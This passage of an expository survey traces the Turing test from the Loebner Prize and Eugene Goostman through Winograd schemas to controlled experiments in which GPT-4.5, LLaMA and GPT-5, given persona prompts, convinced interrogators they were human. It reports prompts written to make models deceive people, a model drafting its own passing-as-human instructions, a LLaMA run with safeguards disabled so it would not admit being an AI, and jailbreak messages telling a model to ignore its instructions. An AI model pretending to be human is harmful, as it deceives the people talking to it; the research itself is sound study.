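The prize committee, which included Weizenbaum, knew that no program of the time could pass a real imitation test, so it made the test easier. Each program and each human witness had a single topic, and the ten judges had to keep to it. The judges also had to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile", and the committee chose them partly because they had no special knowledge of computers. Each judge ranked the programs and people together from least to most human, which decided the prize, and drew a line between those he thought were machines and those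 he thought were people.

Six programs took part, but equipment failures left only two human witnesses, one discussing Shakespeare and the other women's clothing. The organisers also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven so that reporters could meet their deadlines. On average, the judges rated the two people as more human than the programs, but five of the ten judges took the winning program, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, for a human. Three judges took the Shakespeare expert for a machine, at least one of them because she knew too much about Shakespeare.

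PC Therapist used much the same tricks as ELIZA, and not very well. When a judge asked "You're trying to make this difficult for me aren't you?", its reply included the phrase "I am trying to make this difficult for you aren't i?" Such replies didn't give it away because Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as its topic. Shieber, a referee, noted that this is a style rather than a topic, and one in which nonsense is to be expected. He called the strategy "PARRY's finesse" and thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding the loophole. When Shieber asked him how he would have unmasked the program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish and waiting for the program to repeat it, which was against the rules.

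The rule limiting each conversation to one topic was hard to apply and led to hairsplitting. If a witness's topic was Washington, DC, for example, the referees wondered whether a judge could ask if there were many marmosets there, which seemed odd, or many marmosets in the zoo, which was probably fine. A contest that restricts people to one subject no longer tests what Turing wanted to test.

Shieber also thought that the prize was bad for research. He compared it with the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, which Henry Kremer set up in 1959 and a team won in 1977. By 1959 engineers understood the science they needed, so the money could help them solve the remaining problems. An annual prize for the highest flight in Leonardo da Vinci's day would have gone to someone with springs on his shoes, and the next year's entrants would have built bigger springs. Shieber argued that nobody could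 make yearly progress on conversation until the basic science was much further along, and that an annual prize would reward tricks in the meantime.

*Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016) reports Loebner's reply that the contest measured the state of the art. This defence is reasonable in principle, but Robert Epstein, who organised the 1991 contest, concluded from the entries that the field had made little progress since ELIZA, even though most of the field had been working on other things and hadn't entered.

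Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, was blunter. In 1995 he urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize", as Gonçalves recounts, and spare everyone the annual publicity. He offered $100 to anyone who could bring this about. Loebner replied that the contest would end when somebody won the grand prize, and announced that this made Minsky a co-sponsor.

The organisers later dropped the limits on topics, which should have made the contest harder for the programs. Rules about typing speed kept the programs from giving themselves away by answering too fast. But entrants kept looking for characters whose mistakes judges might excuse. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, one of the programs that the 1997 winner narrowly beat posed as a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island and using the internet to call for rescue.

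Loebner died in 2016. The contest was last held in 2019, when public votes replaced the panel of judges. Nobody had won the grand prize when the contest ended, just before language models became good enough to make it interesting.

### Eugene Goostman

Three programmers began work on the chatbot Eugene Goostman in St Petersburg in 2001. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa with a pet guinea pig. One of the programmers, Vladimir Veselov, said they chose the age because a boy of thirteen doesn't know everything but does know something. English was not the boy's first language, so his mistakes seemed natural.

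Goostman convinced 29% of the judges that it was human in a contest with five-minute conversations at Bletchley Park in June 2012. At the Royal Society in June 2014, it convinced ten of the thirty judges, or 33%. Kevin Warwick, who organised the 2014 event for the University of Reading, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

Warwick was relying on the 30% in Turing's forecast, which was never a pass mark. Even if it had been, Goostman would not have been the first program to reach it. PC Therapist convinced half of its judges in Boston in 1991. At a festival in India in 2011, Cleverbot was judged human in 59% of 1,334 votes, including the audience's, compared with 63% for the human witnesses. Those programs faced different rules, and Warwick stressed that his judges could talk about whatever they liked, which was a real improvement on the Boston contest but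 hardly enough to make Goostman's five-minute conversations historic.

The sample was also too small to support much of a claim. With thirty judges, the difference between 29% and 33% is about one person. If ten of thirty judges say "human", the rate over many more games could easily be 20% or 50%.

In Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, Gary Marcus reprints part of a chat between Goostman and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson asked which was bigger, a shoebox or Mount Everest. Goostman said it couldn't make a choice right now and asked where he was from. When Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, it said something between two and four, perhaps three, and asked about his job. Aaronson was trying to catch a machine and needed about two questions. A third of the judges in 2014 either did not ask questions like these or excused the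 answers as a teenager's jokes.

ELIZA, PARRY, PC Therapist and Goostman were all characters who could say something irrelevant without surprising anyone. Their programmers had found that lowering people's expectations of a witness is much easier than meeting ordinary ones, and the contests rewarded them for it. A well-chosen character makes an unthinking machine more likely to pass, so a pass is weaker evidence of thought. Interrogators can therefore recover much of the test's value by asking plain factual questions and not accepting jokes as answers. Aaronson would have quickly exposed these programs, so they discredit lax versions of the test more than they do Turing's.

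### Tests meant to close the loopholes

Stevan Harnad's Total Turing Test, from around 1990, addressed a different complaint, that a machine which only exchanges words may have no idea what they refer to. Harnad, a cognitive scientist, took Searle's Chinese Room seriously and proposed requiring a robot that nobody could tell from a person, both in conversation and in everything people do with their bodies. Such a robot could use the word "apple" and also find an apple, peel it and hand it over. Its words would be connected to things through its own senses. Nobody has held the test as a contest. The physical tasks make it far harder to pass by evasion, but they also make it nearly useless as a goal, because a machine could be extremely intelligent long before it could pass as human in person.

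The Lovelace test, proposed by Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci in 2001, tests for originality. It is based on Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. A machine passes if it produces something and its designers cannot explain how, given what they know of its design and data. It must be able to do this repeatedly, and not through a hardware fault. PC Therapist would fail because Weintraub could have explained every line it printed.

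This test is peculiar when applied to language models. Their developers often can't explain in detail how a model came to write a particular poem, but they can't explain many of its silly mistakes either. A machine can therefore pass because its designers don't understand it well enough, and better tools for looking inside models could turn a pass into a failure without any change to the poem. Mark Riedl proposed a more practical version in 2014, in which a person asks for something, such as a story, that meets certain conditions and then checks whether the machine has met them. Language models now do this routinely, though Riedl's test left it to the person asking to judge whether the stories are any good.

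The Winograd Schema Challenge replaced conversation with multiple-choice questions, so that a machine couldn't evade a question by changing the subject. For example, a machine reads that a large ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam" and has to choose whether "it" means the ball or the table. The answer is the table, since a Styrofoam ball would bounce off. Changing "Styrofoam" to "steel" makes the answer the ball. Grammar doesn't help, because it is the same in both versions, and a crude rule such as picking the first noun gets only one of them right, so the machine seems to need some knowledge of materials.

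Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern developed the challenge from an example by the AI researcher Terry Winograd, and the software company Nuance offered $25,000 for a winner. Scientific American reports that four systems tried 60 questions in the 2016 contest and the best got 58% right. The organisers wanted 90%. Random guessing would get about half of the two-way schemas right.

Three years later, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a language model on tens of thousands of similar sentences, and it reached 90% on the standard collection, which more or less ended the challenge. In 2022 Davis, Morgenstern and other researchers wrote that language models had defeated the challenge, though they did not take this as proof of common sense. The designers had assumed that only something with common sense could do well, but a system could learn a great deal about balls and tables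 from text. The models may have found another loophole, or this may be one way of acquiring some common sense. The scores alone can't show which. Making small changes to the wording is a better test, because a model that relies on familiar phrases will then make mistakes.

Marcus had proposed his own replacement for the imitation test soon after the Goostman announcement. His comprehension test asks a program to watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it, such as why a character in *Breaking Bad* considered having someone killed. It was meant to reward understanding and give no credit for wisecracks. Scientific American reports that Marcus and two colleagues brought some 50 researchers together in Austin, Texas, in January 2015, and that the group decided no single test would be enough, any more than one event could measure athletic ability. They planned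 a set of contests that included the Winograd schemas, school science exams and building things from instructions.

The grand tournament never became the institution its planners hoped for, but researchers took up most of its parts separately. Progress on school exams was quick. Around 2017, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI pointed out that no program scored above 60% on an eighth-grade science test. In 2019, his institute's own system scored above 90% on the multiple-choice part of such a test. Models that accept video can now answer many of the questions Marcus had in mind. He has continued to ask for more, and in 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk that in 2029 AI would still be unable to watch a film and say accurately what was going on.

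In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a test of what a machine can get done. An AI would get $100,000 and have a few months to turn it into a million dollars on an online shopping site. It would have to research products, deal with manufacturers, and write the listings, and people would step in only for tasks such as signing contracts. A program wouldn't get far by changing the subject, because it would be scored on its bank balance. But that score depends on luck and market conditions as well as ability, and a dishonest seller might do better than an honest one.

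No independent body has run Suleyman's test in full. The closest thing to it is a much more limited experiment from 2025, in which Anthropic let its model Claude manage a small shop in the company's office. Claude lost money in the first round, partly by giving discounts to staff who asked for them, and did better in a later one. Such trials are better evidence than Goostman's result of whether AI could disrupt an economy, but they don't test whether it can pass as a person.

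A proposal from 2026 keeps the imitation and drops the humans. In the Generalized Turing Test of Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, one AI model, B, talks to a hidden partner. Half the time the partner is another copy of B, and half the time it is a different model, A, with instructions to imitate B. Then A passes against B if

$$\Pr[B \text{ identifies its partner correctly}] \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon,$$

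where $\epsilon$ is a small margin above guessing. The idea is that a more capable model should be able to imitate a less capable one, but not the other way round. Across nine language models, the resulting scores gave a ranking broadly in line with ordinary benchmarks.

This removes gullible human judges and fixed questions that a model might have seen in training, but it leaves loopholes. Mitropolsky and colleagues give the example of a model, B, that asks its partner for a password which only B's own copies have. No other model could pass against it, however clever. They therefore add a version in which the imitator can question a copy of B beforehand and learn the password. The password problem resembles French's seagull example, since a model can fail for not sharing another's background.

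### A wager and two forecasting questions

Other people have kept human judges and made the test longer. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kapor thought, much as French did, that people draw on a lifetime in a human body when they talk, and that a machine could not learn this from text. Kurzweil expected computing power and knowledge of the brain to grow fast enough to overcome this difficulty.

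They wrote unusually careful rules. Three judges each interview one machine and three people for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours. The machine must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four witnesses by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. So a barely believable machine would fail if the people were obviously human.

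Two hours is a long time to avoid questions about camels. But three judges are very few. If a machine has a chance $p$ of convincing each judge, independently of the others, its chance of convincing at least two is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

For $p = 0.3$ this is about 22%. A machine that most judges would see through could therefore meet the first condition by luck, although it would often still fail on the ranking. If several machines try before the deadline, it is more likely that one will pass by luck.

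Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses imitation tests in its two best-known questions about general AI. The first is about when a "weakly general" system will appear. A single system has to pass a test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal, which was for text conversation. It also has to score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd schemas, do as well as a good student on the mathematics section of the SAT, a college entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The Loebner Prize no longer exists, so someone will have to judge what would have won it.

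The second question has stricter requirements. The imitation test lasts two hours, the participants can send pictures and sound as well as text, and the judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human witnesses. The system must also do well on a wide range of exam questions, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. Both questions require one system to meet all their requirements, so passing the imitation test is only part of the evidence for general intelligence, much as it was for Moor.

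Forecasters brought both dates forward by a decade or more as language models improved in the early 2020s. They have generally put the second system several years after the first, a gap that is probably due more to the model car than to the longer and more hostile conversation.

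## Controlled experiments in which people try to tell chatbots from humans

Contest organisers let programmers choose a character to suit their program, and often had only a few judges. Researchers who run the imitation test as an experiment can match interrogators and witnesses at random, collect hundreds of verdicts, and include a weak program such as ELIZA for comparison. Several groups have tested language models since 2023, with varying degrees of control.

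### Early two-party tests

The largest imitation test so far is probably Human or Not, an online game that AI21 Labs ran in 2023. A player chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether the stranger was a person or a bot. More than 1.5 million people played. Players had to take turns, and the game limited both the length of each message and the time for writing it, according to *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026). The designers gave the bots backstories, slang and deliberate imperfections, and some bots would leave in the middle of a game.

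Players guessed correctly in 68% of all games but in only 60% of games against a bot, so they took bots for people 40% of the time. That is above the 30% in Turing's forecast. The 68% is an average over games with bots and games with people, so players must have recognised real people more than 68% of the time, far more often than they took bots for people. The huge sample makes the percentages precise, but it can't show what would happen in a conversation longer than two minutes.

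Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who were then both at the University of California, San Diego, ran smaller experiments with longer conversations. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, tried several prompts on OpenAI's model GPT-4. With the best one, interrogators called it human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for the human witnesses, according to the summary that Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) give in *Who are you?*

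They ran their next experiment with two colleagues. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22%, and real people 67%. The paper's title, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, is true in the sense that 54% is close to chance, but the interrogators weren't guessing at random, since they recognised most of the people and usually recognised ELIZA as a machine. At these rates, with ties settled by a coin toss, GPT-4 would have won about 43% of three-party games. A newer model, GPT-4o, later reached 77% in the same kind of test.

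A high score in a two-party test therefore did not show how well a model would do alongside a real person. In the few three-party tests of older language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

### The San Diego three-party experiment

In March 2025 Jones and Bergen released the first version of a paper on a much larger three-party test. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), in May 2026, with a longer experiment added.

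The participants were 126 psychology students from the researchers' own university, whose average age was about 21, and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, whose average age was 39. Each person played eight rounds, half as an interrogator and half as a human witness. The interrogator's screen showed two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine. The interrogator wrote first, and each player could send only one message of up to 300 characters before waiting for a reply. After at most five minutes, interrogators chose which one they thought was human, rated their confidence, and gave a reason. Players were not told whether verdicts were right, so interrogators could not learn from their mistakes.

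The machines were GPT-4.5, then one of OpenAI's newest models; LLaMA-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta; GPT-4o; and ELIZA. The software delayed each machine's message based on the number of characters in that message and the one before it, because a paragraph that appeared instantly would have revealed that a machine wrote it.

In a short prompt, Jones and Bergen told all the language models that they were taking part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. The prompt also contained the rules, some recent news, and facts that the human players would know, such as the pay or the psychology department's current courses. In some games, they also gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMA a persona prompt, with instructions to act as a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They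 then collected new games for the main experiment, so luck in the trial run could not inflate the win rates, but the persona results still reflect the best prompt they had found rather than a typical one.

Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The percentages below come from adding up their published counts. (Two of the totals differ slightly from the rounded figures in their text, which gives 36% for GPT-4.5 without the persona and 21% for GPT-4o.)

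| Machine witness | Students | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) | 185 of 254 (72.8%) |
| LLaMA with persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) | 139 of 247 (56.3%) |
| LLaMA without persona | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) | 47 of 123 (38.2%) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) | 50 of 141 (35.5%) |
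| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) | 31 of 133 (23.3%) |
| GPT-4o without persona | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) | 27 of 125 (21.6%) |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. With it, interrogators chose the model as the human almost three times as often as they chose the actual human.

### How much the numbers can bear

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of its 254 games. A 95% confidence interval, which gives a range of true win rates that fit the result reasonably well, is

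$$0.728 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.728 \times 0.272}{254}},$$

or from about 67% to 78%. This formula assumes that the games are independent of one another. That is roughly right, because each interrogator met GPT-4.5 with the persona only once, although the human witnesses played several games. Since the whole interval lies well above 50%, luck is not a plausible explanation of the result. GPT-4.5 meets every one of the four standards of passing.

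Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 50 of 141 games, and the same calculation gives a range of about 28% to 43%. The whole range is below 50%, so interrogators could tell the model from a person, and it failed by the standard of parity. It did win more than 30% of its games after five minutes, as Turing had forecast a machine would, though this is a little uncertain because the range extends just below 30%.

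Most of the standards also give different results for the two groups of participants, though the model was the same and only a few local details in its prompt differed. Among the online participants, GPT-4.5 without the persona won 42% of 76 games, which is not significantly different from 50%. Someone who had run only that half of the experiment could have reported that the model passed without a persona. Among the students it won 28%, which falls short of even Turing's forecast.

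Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, in either group. Combining the groups gives it a lead of 12 percentage points, which is probably real but small for a model that was far more capable than ELIZA at almost everything else. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA.

ELIZA's low score also supports the argument that the other machines passed. A win rate near 50% could mean that a machine imitates people very well or that the interrogators made no effort. Interrogators who made no effort would have picked ELIZA as the human half the time, but these picked it in 23% of games, so they could at least detect a poor imitation.

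### Fifteen minutes instead of five

The median five-minute conversation contained only eight typed messages, so the interrogator might have asked each witness about four questions. To find out whether the machines passed only because interrogators ran out of time, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 new participants through Prolific and made every game last the full fifteen minutes. The median conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they gave the persona to GPT-5 instead.

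Interrogators judged GPT-5 to be the human in 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMA in 84 of 151 (56%), and ELIZA in 16 of 95 (17%). They were no better than chance at telling the person from GPT-5 or LLaMA. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only just statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Jones and Bergen conclude that their earlier result did not depend on time pressure. This holds in the sense that these models can still pass after fifteen minutes. But the win rates were all lower than in the five-minute games with online participants, which are the fair comparison because those participants came from the same website. The rates in those games were 76% for GPT-4.5, 65% for LLaMA and 27% for ELIZA. The difference for GPT-5 may only reflect the change of model from GPT-4.5, and the drops for LLaMA and ELIZA are small enough to be chance. Interrogators in the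 five-minute experiment also did better against LLaMA in longer games, but in the fifteen-minute games, those who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

All of this is consistent with extra time giving a modest benefit or none. These two lengths do not show what would happen in an hour.

### What interrogators asked and what misled them

These interrogators mostly made small talk, whereas Turing had imagined one who asked for a sonnet and set a chess problem. In 61% of the five-minute games they asked about such things as the witness's day or job, and in 50% about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences (a game could count in more than one category). They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

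Small talk is easy for a model to answer, especially if it has been given a persona. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful for identifying models, perhaps because models can draw on the large amount people have written about things like being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Interrogators were most often right in games where they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or used a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, for example by telling it to ignore them. In 1991, Weintraub had recommended using gibberish to expose his own program, PC Therapist.

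This doesn't prove that gibberish works. Few interrogators tried it, and those who did may have been better at the game. To find out, an experimenter would have to tell a randomly chosen half of the interrogators to use gibberish and the other half not to.

Interrogators most often cited style of writing as the reason for their verdicts (27%), followed by the flow of the conversation (23%), and some cited only a feeling. Knowledge could count against a witness, and a witness's not knowing something was one of the reasons that most often accompanied a correct verdict.

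The students were harder to fool than the online participants. They asked more logic and mathematics questions, but they were also more accurate with nearly every other kind of question. One explanation is that they shared a campus with their human witnesses and could ask about places to have lunch. Even so, they judged GPT-4.5, rather than their fellow student, to be the human 69% of the time. Age, knowledge of language models and frequent use of chatbots made no consistent difference to accuracy.

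Some interrogators even chose ELIZA as the human. One wrote that an AI would not be so rude. Weizenbaum's secretary may have believed that ELIZA understood her, but these interrogators chose it because they expected an AI to be polite and helpful, and ELIZA was neither.

### Why a machine can seem more human than a person

Interrogators can mistake a machine for a human more often than they correctly identify real people. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare a witness with their own idea of how people write in a chat window and how AI writes. A model can match their idea of a person better than a particular person does, especially if that person is stiff or unusually well informed.

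For this reason they think the test measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. In 1950, being able to discuss poetry would have been almost enough to show that a machine was intelligent. Computers have since become good at many things that were once seen as signs of intelligence in people, so interrogators now look for personality, humour and mistakes. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the study, Bergen adds that the models won by making mistakes as people do, rather than by showing how much they knew.

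The win rates support this interpretation. GPT-4.5 was equally intelligent with and without the persona, yet it won 73% of games with it and about 35% without it. A test of intelligence should not give such different results because a model starts using slang. Some intelligence may still be necessary. ELIZA could not have followed the persona prompt, and a model has to understand much of what an interrogator says to stay in character for fifteen minutes.

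Jones and Bergen also argue that superficial tricks can make a model fail but can't alone make it succeed, because a winning machine has to seem more human than half of the people it competes with. This seems too generous, because a superficial trick can win a direct comparison if interrogators decide largely by style and a persona gives the machine a more casual style than the real person has. They themselves suggest that human witnesses might have equalled GPT-4.5 if someone had also told them to act like an introverted nineteen-year-old. An experiment that gave both witnesses the same persona would show how much of the machine's lead came from the role.

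### Who should get the credit for the persona

People wrote the prompt that made GPT-4.5 pass, so they arguably deserve part of the credit. The shy young person it was prompted to play is also a convenient character for a machine, much as Eugene Goostman was.

Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model without any would lose at once by admitting what it is. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no persona prompt. This reply works well for the question of what a fraudster can do with a language model, because the fraudster can write a prompt, but less well for the question of what the model can work out for itself. The shorter prompt told GPT-4.5 its goal and the rules, but the model still could not find a way of writing that people would accept as human. Bergen said that models may lack the ability "to figure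 out what it would take to appear human-like".

Segersven and Henttonen (2026) later tested something close to this in *Cultural Competence in Context*. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the experiment description that human participants received and asked it to write a prompt that would help a language model play the part. They then used that prompt, adding only an instruction to match the number of words in the human's answer.

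The researchers ran the test in Finnish, which they expected to be harder for the model. Developers collect much less text in Finnish than in English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the formal language. The researchers preregistered their prediction that judges would identify the model more often than chance.

They were wrong. In 36 completed games, judges ended up right in 17 and wrong in 16, and three gave their verdict with so little confidence that the analysis counted them as undecided. Segersven and Henttonen summarise this as an identification ratio, the number of correct verdicts minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by all verdicts:

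$$\frac{17-16}{36} \approx 0.03.$$

A perfect group of judges would score 1, and a group that guessed would score about 0. Because there were so few games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right roughly twice as often as they were wrong. So although these judges did not manage to recognise the model, the study can't show that Finns in general are unable to.

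A newer model wrote a prompt that worked well enough, which weakens the objection about the persona. The experimenters still had to ask for the prompt, and the instruction about length helped, because a machine that writes three sentences when a person writes five words is easy to spot.

### Colloquial Finnish as a misleading clue

After each question, the Finnish judges said which witness they thought was human and why, giving 178 verdicts with explanations. Segersven and Henttonen sorted these by the kind of evidence the judge relied on. In about a third, the judge relied on language, mostly colloquial words, grammar or typing mistakes. The identification ratio for these verdicts was −0.35, meaning wrong verdicts far outnumbered right ones.

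In one exchange, a judge asked what advice the witnesses would give to their ten-year-old selves. One answer was relaxed and colloquial, with a word like "gonna" and a missing comma. The other was tidier and recommended buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge decided based on writing style, citing the missing comma. Segersven and Henttonen use this exchange to show how colloquial language misled people. The model had written its own instructions on how to sound human, and it overdid the informality that judges were looking for, while the Finns often typed carefully.

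Judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes (a ratio of 0.14), and perhaps when they probed for known weaknesses of language models (0.29, though this result could be chance). The sorting was rough, because the two researchers at first disagreed on 39% of the verdicts. The result for language is still large enough to take seriously, and it supports the suspicion that a model can pass as human because of its style.

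Segersven and Henttonen conclude more broadly that the test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community. In their line of research, sociologists use imitation games played only by people to see whether an outsider can pass as an insider. In one such study, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority. That makes it odd that a language model could do so. The judges may have watched for stiff writing and paid less attention to what only a Finn would know because they were now looking for a machine rather than an outsider.

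### Better interrogators and longer conversations

All the San Diego interrogators were ordinary people, and none earned more for a correct verdict, so they may not have tried very hard. Someone who suspects that a caller is trying to steal their savings has more reason to concentrate than a student who gets course credit either way.

The closest experiment to a test with technical judges is TuringHotel, in which Di Maio and colleagues had people and machines meet in group chats. Thirteen of the 17 human participants came from computing. The software placed four participants in a room for three minutes without telling them how many were machines, then asked each of them, including the machines, which of the others were human. The people scored 72%.

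That result is hard to interpret as evidence that technical people can spot machines. Di Maio and colleagues write that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else. A person who guessed would then be right one time in eight, and 72% would be excellent. They also report that half of the participants whom people labelled human were machines, and that people found about two thirds of the real humans. If the 72% counts each label separately, as accuracy figures often do, it is unimpressive. People wrongly called one machine human for every human they correctly found, so their mistakes, including the humans they missed, equalled the total number of humans. Someone who called everybody a machine would have scored the same.

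The machines in TuringHotel were also poor opponents. They were small open models, which anyone can download. The people's messages averaged 5.3 words, and the machines' were more than three times as long. The machines also sent more messages and made about half as many spelling mistakes. A result from 17 people and such talkative machines is weak evidence of how programmers would do against GPT-5 with a good persona.

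Another kind of expert knows the subject or the person that the machine is imitating. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Robert French would have predicted this sort of failure, and it suggests that insiders who ask about their own experience may be better at spotting the machine than people who make small talk.

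Friends should be even better judges. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that imitated one of the paper's authors, using ten years of the author's private messages. Twenty friends and colleagues acted as interrogators. In 20 rounds that paired the machine with the real author, they picked the author 13 times. In 10 rounds that paired it with another friend pretending to be the author, they picked the machine 7 times. Neither result differs significantly from chance. But 13 out of 20 would not be very surprising even if the friends' true accuracy against the machine were 80%, so this is far from showing that a machine can replace someone among people who know them. The game also gave players a topic to discuss, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, to keep them from asking what they had given the author for a birthday. That question would probably have ended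 many rounds quickly.

Jones and Bergen list expert interrogators, rewards for accuracy, practice with feedback, and conversations of an hour or more as topics for future research. No published controlled test seems to have combined recruited experts with a leading language model yet, and none seems to have included an hour of continuous questioning. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but each participant acted as judge and witness at the same time, and the judges asked a median of only five questions. The most recent model in the general tests, ChatGPT 5.2, already has successors.

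Researchers have preserved the conversations, so others can study them without recruiting new participants. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), for example, uses 557 pairs of the San Diego transcripts to test language models as judges.

Giving interrogators feedback might change the results more than any of the other missing experiments. Interrogators who judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of games were noticing a real difference between the two witnesses but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. If someone had told them after each game which witness was the machine, they might have learned within a few rounds to distrust the young, introverted character GPT-4.5 was prompted to play. Whoever wrote the prompts could then change the character, and the interrogators would have to learn to recognize the new one.

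## Imitation beyond chat, and whether it tracks other abilities

In a chat, a machine can pass as human because interrogators like its style. It has much less room for style when it only has to caption a photograph or give the first word that "ocean" brings to mind. Such small tasks also let researchers compare machines that can't chat, and see whether the best imitators also perform the tasks best.

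*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, tested people and machines on six such tasks. Three used mainly language: captioning an image, giving a word association, and holding a conversation. The other three used mainly vision: naming the dominant colour of a picture, listing three things in it, and looking at it while a camera tracked the participant's eyes. The study collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In a typical test, a judge saw one answer and said whether a human or a machine had produced it.

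Some of the rules helped the machines. The researchers told the people writing captions to avoid spelling mistakes, special characters and proper names, all of which might have shown that a person was writing. When two copies of GPT-3 got stuck repeating themselves, the researchers threw the conversation away and generated another. The judges also couldn't ask questions. In the conversation task, they read a chat between two other parties who had not been trying to expose anyone.

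### The detectability score

Zhang and colleagues summarise each task with what they call imitation detectability. It is the average of the share of human answers that judges label as human and the share of machine answers that they label as machine:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,p(\text{says human} \mid \text{human}) + p(\text{says machine} \mid \text{machine})\,\right].$$

Judges recognised 67% of the human captions and 46% of the machine captions. The score for captions is the average of the two, ½(0.67 + 0.46) = 0.565. Perfect judges would score 1, and judges who guessed would score 0.5. The table shows how well people did as judges, and its scores for the three vision tasks were calculated from the published shares in the same way.

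| Task | Human answers recognised | Machine answers recognised | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67% | 46% | 0.57 |
| Word associations | 58% | 47% | 0.53 |
| Conversations | 66% | 47% | 0.57 |
| Dominant colour | 55% | 61% | 0.58 |
| Objects in a picture | 53% | 63% | 0.58 |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 0.57 |

If a judge in a three-party test assesses each witness separately and breaks ties with a coin toss, the machine's win rate is exactly $1 - D$, where $D$ is the score. Under these assumptions, the captioning systems would win about 44% of the time.

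A score near 0.5 can also come from bad judging. A judge who calls everything human gets every human right and every machine wrong, which averages to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by including absurd answers, such as a caption that repeated one word, and judges spotted over 75% of them on average. But when they laid real eye movements over the wrong picture, judges did no better than guessing. People evidently can't read eye movements very well, so a machine that fools them this way hasn't achieved much.

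Scores can also fall below 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.44 at listing objects in pictures, so judges found its lists slightly more human than those written by people.

The researchers also ran a small live test in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 at the same time. Judges were right in all ten conversations, but in three of them the roles were reversed and the person pretended to be a machine. Seven correct verdicts in the other seven are compatible with a true accuracy of about 60%. In a larger run of 188 trials, they used a LLaMA model with its safeguards switched off so that it would not say it was an AI. Judges made mistakes in this run, though fewer as the conversations got longer.

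### Are better imitators more capable?

Zhang and colleagues report that imitation had "minimal correlation with conventional AI performance metrics". In their example, a dog in a photograph is hard to see and most people take it for a wolf. A machine that also says "wolf" is wrong, but it imitates people better than one that correctly says "dog".

The comparison behind this claim covers only image captioning, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds against treating imitation as a sign of general ability. It sets detectability beside two standard scores, BLEU and CIDEr. BLEU counts how many of the words and phrases in a machine's caption also appear in captions that people wrote for the same image. CIDEr is similar but gives more weight to distinctive phrases. A captioning system called GIT beat another, BLIP, on these scores, but BLIP was better at passing as human.

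BLEU and CIDEr measure resemblance to human writing by overlap in wording, so the result shows that such overlap is a poor guide to whether people find a caption humanlike. This is useful for building captioning systems, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a good imitator is likely to be good at mathematics or at planning a cyberattack.

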